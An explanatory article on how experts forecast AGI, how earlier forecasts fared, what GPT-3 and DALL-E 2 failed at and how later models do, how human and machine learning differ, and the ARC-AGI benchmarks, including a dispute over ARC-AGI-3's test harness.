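Computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists mostly predicted similar futures in a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, although journalists often describe a split between companies that promise AGI and academics who doubt it. The institute compared the groups in pairs on each question and found 32 statistically significant differences in 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

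Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI in 2030. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* (2026), the groups' answers were spread fairly similarly, though the AI experts and the public leaned slightly towards rapid progress and the superforecasters towards slower progress.

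Neither study provides much evidence about the companies in the headlines. Only 27 of Karger's AI experts came from industry, and the published comparison combines them with policy specialists. Of the institute's 76 industry panelists, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Most industry respondents in these surveys worked elsewhere and may have no more reason than a professor to expect AGI by 2028.

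Anthropic has since published figures for its own staff in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Of those staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. More than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of American workers. The comparison is with the public, however, and no academics took part. Some of the staff's optimism may come from their experience with AI at work, since 59% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the American adults who used AI at work.

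Academics and company researchers do differ on trust. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A professor who distrusts OpenAI's motives may still agree with its forecasts, so the difference in trust could make the two groups look further apart on timing than they are.

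Prominent researchers don't divide neatly between academia and industry either. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both academic pioneers of deep learning, expect major advances soon. Bengio has said that people thought AI would take decades or centuries, but that it "might be just in a few years", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In September 2026 Hinton called a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", which makes sense only if he thinks machines far more capable than today's could exist by then.

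Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later ran Tesla's AI work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence. Some academics say that AGI is already here.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, suggested to AFP in 2025 that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies investing heavily in them. If so, optimism among company staff is weak evidence about whether AGI is near, because the optimists held their views before joining. The same applies to skepticism among researchers who stay at universities because they think the companies are on the wrong track.

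Company researchers also see new models months before anyone else, which would make their forecasts more informative, but many own shares that gain value if people believe those forecasts, which would have the opposite effect. None of these surveys separated the two effects, which would require asking the same researchers for forecasts before and after they joined a company.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly agreed about the next few years. They expected AI systems to get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually at developing AI, changing gradually from assistants into autonomous developers. Their predictions diverged after that point, which partly explains why dates for AGI differ so much among people who look at the same systems. Someone who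 thinks automated research will speed itself up can expect AGI a few years after the first automated researcher, while someone who expects progress to stay slow may add decades.

### How past forecasts have done

Some shorter-term predictions can already be checked, unlike a forecast for 2047. In the 2016 survey, researchers' median date for AI to write a good high-school essay was 2026. ChatGPT was doing this well enough to alarm teachers by early 2023, roughly three years earlier.

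The forecast date for every task has moved earlier in each of the AI Impacts surveys, which suggests that respondents underestimate progress. A forecast should already include any progress the forecaster can foresee, so new information should move the date later about as often as earlier. Different people answered each time, which weakens this evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute has seen the same movement in its fixed panel. It asked members to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

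Forecasts of test scores have been less accurate. In late 2025, the institute asked experts to predict the best AI's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute wrote that the median expert appeared to be "substantially underestimating" progress. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. According to a note below the article, earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

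The institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, an online wiki. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The same year, 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

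Superforecasters, who have the better record in geopolitics, were further off than the experts on the Olympiad. In the spring 2026 survey, however, they expected faster progress than the experts on one measure, the research group METR's estimate of the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% success. METR measures length in hours of skilled human work. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, and experts by 2030. Both groups expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

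These errors don't directly imply an earlier date for AGI. A model can master a test without gaining other human abilities, as GPT-5's uneven scores on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues showed. A forecaster could therefore expect models to master every test later than they do and still be right about a 2050 date for AGI.

The boldest company forecasts have instead been too early. Musk predicted that AI would surpass any single person by the end of 2025, but the strongest models then still lacked abilities that nearly everyone has. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027, and Altman's and Legg's run about a year longer.

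## What did GPT-3 and DALL-E fail at, and do their successors?

GPT-3 often made mistakes about everyday physical and social situations, and DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Later models do much better on most of the tests that showed these problems. They still make more mistakes on unusual requests, and their success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-3

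Brown and colleagues reported in their GPT-3 paper that the model's longer texts sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contradicted earlier sentences. They had also noticed informally that GPT-3 had trouble with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, although it did well on PIQA, a published test of physical common sense.

GPT-3's measured failures were mostly in tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. It did little better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues thought this might be because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, which could make tasks that require looking back harder.

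The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", describes scaling alone as likely to run into limits, so it suggests adding human judgements, training by trial and error, and images. OpenAI later used all three, so a newer model's success on a test that GPT-3 failed does not show that more text and computing power would have been enough.

### Stories with a missing ending

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known outside test of GPT-3 in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Each prompt was the start of a brief story that a person should be able to finish using common sense.

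In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 short scenarios to continue. In one, you add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half. In a third, a lawyer has stained trousers and a stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model learns "correlations between words, and nothing more".

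Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 runs of their GPT-3 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

GPT-3 failed 45% of Marcus and Davis's prompts, but they called the totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game handled well and kept no record of them, so nobody can work out how often GPT-3 failed at questions of this kind.

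Some of Marcus and Davis's marking is also debatable. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using his eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon. They marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt was already absurd.

### Was the prompt to blame?

Many users replied that a bad answer may only reflect a bad prompt. A July 2020 blog post, *GPT-3*, went further, claiming that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". *GPT 3*, a widely read collection of experiments by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, described using the model as writing prompts to teach it what one wants. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so a bad ending may be a plausible continuation of a story in which a thirsty person drinks something without being able to smell it, even if that ending is wrong about grape juice.

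The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* gave GPT-3 questions that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tested it. The author put a short text before the questions saying that the physicist Stephen Hawking was answering "clearly and correctly", and GPT-3 answered them all well.

Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They showed that GPT-3 chose the right answer about the juice when they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question, but they objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

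Both sides have a point. A few failures with one or two wordings can't prove that a model is unable to do something, because it might succeed with a different wording or different settings. A few successes are also weak evidence of ability. The rewritten juice question had only two options, so a random guess would have been right half the time. Marcus and Davis had good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it had learned nothing except correlations between words.

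Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022. Four answers were right, one was questionable and one was wrong. In response, Davis and Marcus reran 80 of their prompts in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

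They pointed out that Alexander had picked only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that a log with six frogs has seven after two leave and three join. In 2022 it answered five. The newer version went off topic less often and gave fewer bizarre answers, but its errors were subtler and easier to miss.

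Retests are also less reliable because developers can read published failures and may correct those specific answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, described a question about a spurious correlation that had earlier drawn rambling replies but later drew the same sensible reply every time. The title suggests that OpenAI had corrected that answer specially. That is possible, but a model whose answers had become less variable would behave the same way, and Davis and Marcus also saw less variation in their rerun.

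Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his tests up to July 2025 and includes no rerun of the 2020 prompts. His later tests cover mathematics and science problems, poetic metre and pictures of unusual body parts.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of research, still lists physical reasoning as a weakness. It describes weak performance in formal physics by models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which are well behind the models of late 2026. Formal physics problems require several steps of deduction and calculation, so they are much harder than the question about cheese. The survey attributes many of these failures to learning from text alone, and reports that developers increasingly connect models to programs that can run code or simulate physics.

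### What a red cube on a blue cube demands

For pictures, the clearest failures concerned compositionality, which means building the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. The caption "a red cube on top of a blue cube" describes two objects, x and y, for which all of the following must be true:

cube(x) and red(x) and cube(y) and blue(y) and on(x, y)

The data-labelling company Surge AI compared DALL-E to a "bag-of-words" system, which registers only which words occur in a caption. Such a system can't distinguish "a red cube on top of a blue cube" from "a blue cube on top of a red cube", because both captions contain the same words. Even if it always drew one red cube and one blue cube, stacked, it would put the right one on top only half the time.

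The first DALL-E had trouble with the positions of objects and with writing inside pictures, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. When other researchers tested CLIP and similar models on captions and pictures that required attention to how the parts fit together, none did significantly better than chance. More seriously, *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) found that DALL-E 2 broke the basic rules by which words in a caption refer to things in the picture. The researchers chose captions to bring out this fault, so their study gives no general error rate.

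In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote 14 difficult captions and got ten pictures for each. At least one picture was fully correct for five of the captions, but no caption got ten correct pictures. No picture was correct for the caption asking for a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster. For a caption about an old man talking to his parents, DALL-E 2 never drew two people older than him. But six of ten pictures correctly showed a couple caught in a downpour without umbrellas. DALL-E 2 also drew a New England maple tree without leaves in January, which the testers had expected to be difficult.

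Marcus and colleagues noted that the right measure depends on the use. An artist who picks the best of ten pictures needs one good one, whereas a safety-critical system needs to be right nearly every time. If each picture is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chances are:

- at least one of ten is correct: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰
- all ten are correct: p¹⁰

If a system has a 20% chance of being correct on each of ten independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of being correct at least once and practically no chance of being correct every time. Even at 90% per attempt, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The same system can therefore look excellent or hopeless, depending on which figure its developers or critics report.

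### Testing the relations between objects

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a larger test. They took 15 relations, such as "in", "on", "pushing" and "helping", and made five captions for each from randomly chosen things, such as a box, a knife, a robot and an iguana. They kept the first 18 pictures that DALL-E 2 produced for each of the 75 captions, 1,350 in all. For ten captions each, 169 participants picked the pictures that matched.

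On average, raters accepted 22% of the pictures, with 17% for physical relations and 28% for relations in which a person or animal acts on something. No relation scored significantly above 50%. Acceptance also varied widely between captions for the same relation. Raters accepted 87% of the pictures of a child touching a bowl, but only 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana.

DALL-E 2 also drew "a spoon in a cup" easily but not "a cup on a spoon". Conwell and Ullman concluded that even its correct pictures probably came from seeing many spoons in cups, not from understanding "in" or "on". This is a good argument, because someone who understands a relation can apply it to unfamiliar objects. But the study didn't compare DALL-E 2's pictures with ones drawn by people, so it doesn't show how high a score was achievable, particularly for vague relations such as "hindering".

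In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with DALL-E 3, the next version. They had to reword 25 of the 75 captions, mostly because OpenAI's filters blocked words such as "kicking". DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", average agreement among raters rose from below 40% to above 80%.

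They then reversed the roles in 30 captions, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Scores fell significantly, most for "chasing", "on" and "in", but hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where reversing the order doesn't change the meaning. DALL-E 3 also did poorly on most captions that combined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

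Fu and colleagues suspected that reversed captions were harder because such scenes are rare in the training data. They used GPT-3 to estimate how probable each caption was as English text and compared these estimates with the raters' scores. The correlation was 0.09, so this measure explains almost none of the variation. The contrast between relations is better evidence for their view.

### A bet on five pictures

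In June 2022, Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research". A reader, Vitor, replied that solving them would be about as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five captions, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image generator produced at least one fully correct picture in ten tries for three of the five.

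DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in Scott Alexander's bet on AI image composition. Alexander declared victory in September 2022 in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* on Astral Codex Ten, scoring Google's Imagen at three out of five. Surge AI's raters gave Imagen one, and he withdrew the claim. In January 2024 the raters gave DALL-E 3 two. Surge AI still expected somebody to win the bet by 2025, but doubted that it measured image understanding very well. Later in 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader's post on LessWrong, scored Imagen 3 at four, while Alexander gave similar pictures three.

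On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five correctly, each on the first attempt. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported that Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won. The result counts against Vitor's claim, because few people would say that GPT-4o had human-level intelligence. It took three years, though, rather than the few months Alexander had predicted.

They still disagreed about what the win proved. Alexander thinks AI moves from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that people do nothing fundamentally different. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the captions had been public for three years and could have been in the training data.

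Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also correctly illustrated one of Marcus's own captions, in which a scientist in a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. But it failed four times with a longer caption that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

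Alexander himself found that GPT-4o could not correctly draw a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven with a key in its mouth sat on its shoulder. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admits this is a guess about the cause. He expected systems that can draw a picture in stages and check it against the instruction to solve the problem.

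| Failure | System and year | Test and result | Later result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing word meanings and sentences | GPT-3, 2020 | Little better than chance on two published tests | GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing on a different test, the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Probably overcome |
| Everyday reasoning | GPT-3, 2020 | 45% success on 157 runs of selected prompts | 50% on 80 prompts with the 2022 version | Little change by 2022; these figures don't cover newer models |
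| Physical reasoning | GPT-3, 2020 | Wrong answers to informal questions about melting cheese and the like | Weaknesses in formal physics for o1 and o3-mini, on harder problems | Not settled for the newest models |
| Relations between two things | DALL-E 2, 2022 | Raters accepted 22% of pictures | DALL-E 3 above 80% for "on", "in" and "near", but worse on reversed captions | Largely overcome for common scenes |
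| The five captions in the bet | DALL-E 2, 2022 | 0 of 5 | GPT-4o 5 of 5 in June 2025 | Overcome |
| Long or strange captions | DALL-E 2, 2022 | 5 of 14 captions had a correct picture; none had ten | GPT-4o failed a new caption four times in 2025 | Persisted in 2025 |

### Common answers come more easily

The tiger and the rabbit are an example of a wider pattern. Language models learn to predict likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter, such as decoding a message.

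GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports. The rule for decoding was the same in both cases. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and it would not matter how common those answers are. Suppose instead that the model decodes imperfectly, so that the first factor is 9 times as large for the correct answer as for a near miss, but the near miss is 20 times as common in ordinary English. The model then favours the near miss by 20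 to 9.

The 51% and 13% are for a model from 2023, so they don't show how large the effect is in 2026. Informal tests suggest that something similar still affects image generators. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked a newer OpenAI image generator to remove a particular leg from a spider. It removed the wrong one, and after he tried to correct this, the spider had five legs and a piece of another floating beside it. Seven legs may be hard to draw because nearly every spider in a training set has eight. This is one person's experience with one drawing, though he thought the result was closer to what he wanted than anything he had got from earlier generators.

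### Confident mistakes

Language models also state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and, when he doesn't know something, "will just fake it". Training to predict text doesn't directly reward a model for admitting ignorance. Many tests make this worse by giving a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only help the score.

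Newer models still have this fault. In 2025 Marcus found that GPT-4o misdescribed the faulty pictures it had just drawn. In Keleher's spider test, Google's Gemini did report that its picture was wrong, which Keleher called "a huge step forward", but the spider still had eight legs. A model that can detect its mistakes is safer to use even if it can't correct them, because the user knows not to rely on the answer.

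### Half the time or nearly always

METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that AI can complete also show how much harder it is to succeed reliably than sometimes. Besides the 80% time horizon, METR publishes a 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

In May 2026, METR estimated that the early version of Claude Mythos had a 50% chance of completing tasks that were 16 hours long, or possibly longer, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that were three hours and six minutes long. The first figure is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. On these estimates, tasks had to be at least five times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

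Many jobs require a success rate well above 80%. If a project consists of five three-hour tasks, each with an 80% chance of success and no way to repair an earlier mistake, the chance of completing it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A system that checks its work and tries again would do better. People also fail at long tasks, but the horizons don't measure how often, because they use human working time only to measure a task's length.

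## How does human learning differ from machine learning?

People usually need far less practice than machines to learn a new task, though the newest language models can pick up some unfamiliar games as quickly as a person. People also keep learning all their lives, and they acquire physical skills that are still difficult for robots. Researchers disagree about how much of this is innate and how much comes from earlier experience.

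### Five ingredients

The best-known account from cognitive science is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). It contrasts recognising patterns, which neural networks did well at the time, with building models of the world that a person can use to explain events, imagine alternatives and make plans.

The main example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind trained a network called DQN to play it by trial and error, using only the screen and the score. After about 924 hours of play, DQN reached less than 10% of the level of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions came close to the tester's score, but they also needed hundreds of hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes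 of expert play on YouTube and matched the tester within 20 minutes. They tested only themselves, and informally, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Lake and colleagues traced such differences to five ingredients. The first is intuitive physics. By two months of age, babies expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to vanish or pass through each other. One theory is that the mind works like the physics simulator in a video game, so a person can predict what a tower of blocks will do if someone bumps the table or some of the blocks are lead. A Facebook network called PhysNet could judge as well as people, from a photograph, whether a real tower would fall. But it needed at least 100,000 training scenes and could answer only that question, and only for towers of two to four blocks.

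The second is intuitive psychology, or understanding that others have goals and beliefs. Someone who stops another person from reaching a box seems to be hindering them, unless the box contains something dangerous that the other person doesn't know about. A learner that relies on visual cues needs a new rule for each such case, but one that reasons about goals and beliefs doesn't. Intuitive psychology also helps someone watching an expert play Frostbite work out that the birds are dangerous without being killed by one.

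The third and fourth are causal models, which represent how something comes about, and compositionality. Lake and two colleagues had combined them in a program that treated a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes and built new characters from strokes it already knew. After practice on five alphabets, it could recognise an unfamiliar character from a single example about as well as people, who had an error rate of 4%. The best neural networks with the same practice had an error rate of 23%.

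The fifth is learning to learn, where learning earlier tasks makes later ones easier. Networks could already do this to some extent. After learning 13 Atari games by copying an expert network, one network needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that otherwise took four or five million. That is still five to nine hours of play, and Lake and colleagues found that people could reach those scores in minutes.

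### DeepMind's reply

Lake and colleagues took no position on whether the ingredients were innate or learned. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), DeepMind researchers including Botvinick, Barrett, Hassabis, Legg and de Freitas agreed with the list but wanted machines to learn the ingredients instead of having engineers write detailed knowledge into a program. Writing in the knowledge can work for physics, which scientists understand well, but they doubted that anyone could do it for Japanese cooking or ice skating. They also argued that the character program depended on its designers' long experience of handwriting, a kind of hidden training.

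They pointed to a DeepMind network that could draw plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, and that also worked on faces without any change to its design. Lake and colleagues had already discussed this network, objecting that it needed extensive training beforehand and sometimes drew versions too far from the original.

Later events mostly support Botvinick and colleagues about method. GPT-3 and its successors acquired their abilities through training, without hand-written physics or psychology modules. But training didn't provide every ingredient at once. DALL-E 2, for example, had trouble with simple arrangements of objects.

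### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that a good deal was already on the slate. He described thinking as the result of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here, a stands for built-in procedures, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge, and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero.

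Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's programmers had built tree search into AlphaGo Zero, in addition to the rules and the other items that Silver and colleagues had listed. DeepMind also used the symmetry of the Go board in training, but didn't do this for its later chess program, since a chess position doesn't keep its value when rotated. Marcus took this as a sign that people were still choosing the right structure for each game.

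DeepMind and Marcus agree on most of what was built into AlphaGo Zero, but disagree about what it means. DeepMind emphasised that the program became stronger without human games, while Marcus emphasised the structure that remained, including the rules and tree search. He pointed out that DQN, the Atari system, had neither built in, and inferred that it couldn't have mastered Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to this extra structure. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

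DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, tested part of his argument. Its designers didn't give it a simulator of the rules, so it learned its own model of how each game worked. It matched the earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and also did extremely well on Atari games. The full rules were therefore not essential, but MuZero still had a built-in tree search.

Marcus also noted how specialised AlphaGo Zero's skill was. A human player can try to lose on purpose, use a board of a different size or say whether a position is symmetrical, but AlphaGo Zero could do none of these without retraining. He wanted researchers to consider building more general abilities into AI systems. In a debate with Yann LeCun in October 2017, he listed ten candidates, including representations of objects, places and causes. LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus admitted that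 his case for building in such abilities was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems.

### Counting the data

AlphaGo Zero learned from far more games of Go than a human professional plays. A professional who played ten games every day for 30 years would play 109,500. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three-day training run, about 45 times as many. Lake and colleagues thought that Lee Sedol had probably played only about 50,000 games in his life.

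GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. The psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded conversations in 42 homes and estimated in 1995 that by the age of four, children of professional parents had heard about 45 million words and children in the poorest families about 13 million.

| Skill | Human experience | Machine experience | Ratio |
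|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 109,500 games (ten a day for 30 years) | 4.9 million games (AlphaGo Zero, three days) | 45 |
| Go | About 50,000 games (Lee Sedol, estimated) | 4.9 million games | 98 |
| Frostbite | About 2 hours | 924 hours (DQN) | 462 |
| Language | 45 million words (by age four, professional families) | About 225 billion words (GPT-3) | 5,000 |

These ratios are rough because a Go professional also learns from teachers and books, which pass on what other players discovered. Silver and colleagues put the human tradition at millions of games over thousands of years, so AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games seem less excessive when compared with that tradition than with one player's games. Machines have also come to need fewer games. The original AlphaGo had learned from 100 million or more by the time it faced Lee.

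A four-year-old has much less knowledge than GPT-3, which was trained on text about law, programming and history in several languages. But a child receives more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 were trained on as text. Vision can't fully explain how children learn language, however, because blind children learn to talk too.

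One common reply is that evolution also supplied data, since a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. On this view, researchers should compare a language model's training with evolution and childhood together. Lake and colleagues accepted that people start with far more than a neural network does, and said this was their point. But they doubted that ordinary training could do what evolution did, because evolution changes the structure of the brain, while training only adjusts the connection strengths in a fixed design.

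Marcus rejected the claim that evolution is just another kind of learning, calling it one of the weakest replies he had heard. He argued that if "learning" covers any change over time, rock formations are also products of learning. In his view, evolution builds prior knowledge into animals, so it supports his case for building some into machines.

Counting evolution as part of human training makes the comparison with machines fairer, but it explains some skills better than others. Evolution may have prepared babies to track objects and learn language. But English words and Go openings are too recent for evolution to have stored them, so a child still has to learn them from a small amount of experience.

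### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. By this definition, skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaGo Zero is extremely good at Go, but playing 4.9 million games to learn it lowers its measured intelligence.

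In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written partly as a dialogue, one speaker likes the definition of intelligence as efficient learning but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Others may object that this definition ignores what a system can already do, which matters more to an employer.

Chollet also built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, in line with research on infants that Lake and Marcus also rely on. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the test puzzles, mainly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%. *Understanding and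 Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses whether this result showed that o3 was intelligent or that the test was a poor measure of intelligence.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Scores on it also rose quickly, from about 3% for o3 that spring to 24.03% for the best entry in the 2025 competition, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

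Part of the rise may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how a company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have benefited from something like this, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched the numbers in the grids to ARC's colours, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. A model trained this way would be good at the puzzles without being an efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

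### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness dispute

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore. It therefore resembles the Frostbite comparison, except that the player has never seen the game and the score depends on how few actions it takes. For each level that a machine completes, the basic formula is:

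S = (h / a)²

The score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the machine used and h is the number used by a mid-ranked performer among the people who finished the level. A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many as the person scores 25%. Extra credit for using fewer actions than the person is capped, unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

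When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it without having seen it before. But OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

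OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a long record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, its model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it tested the change directly, using the same model and the same games.

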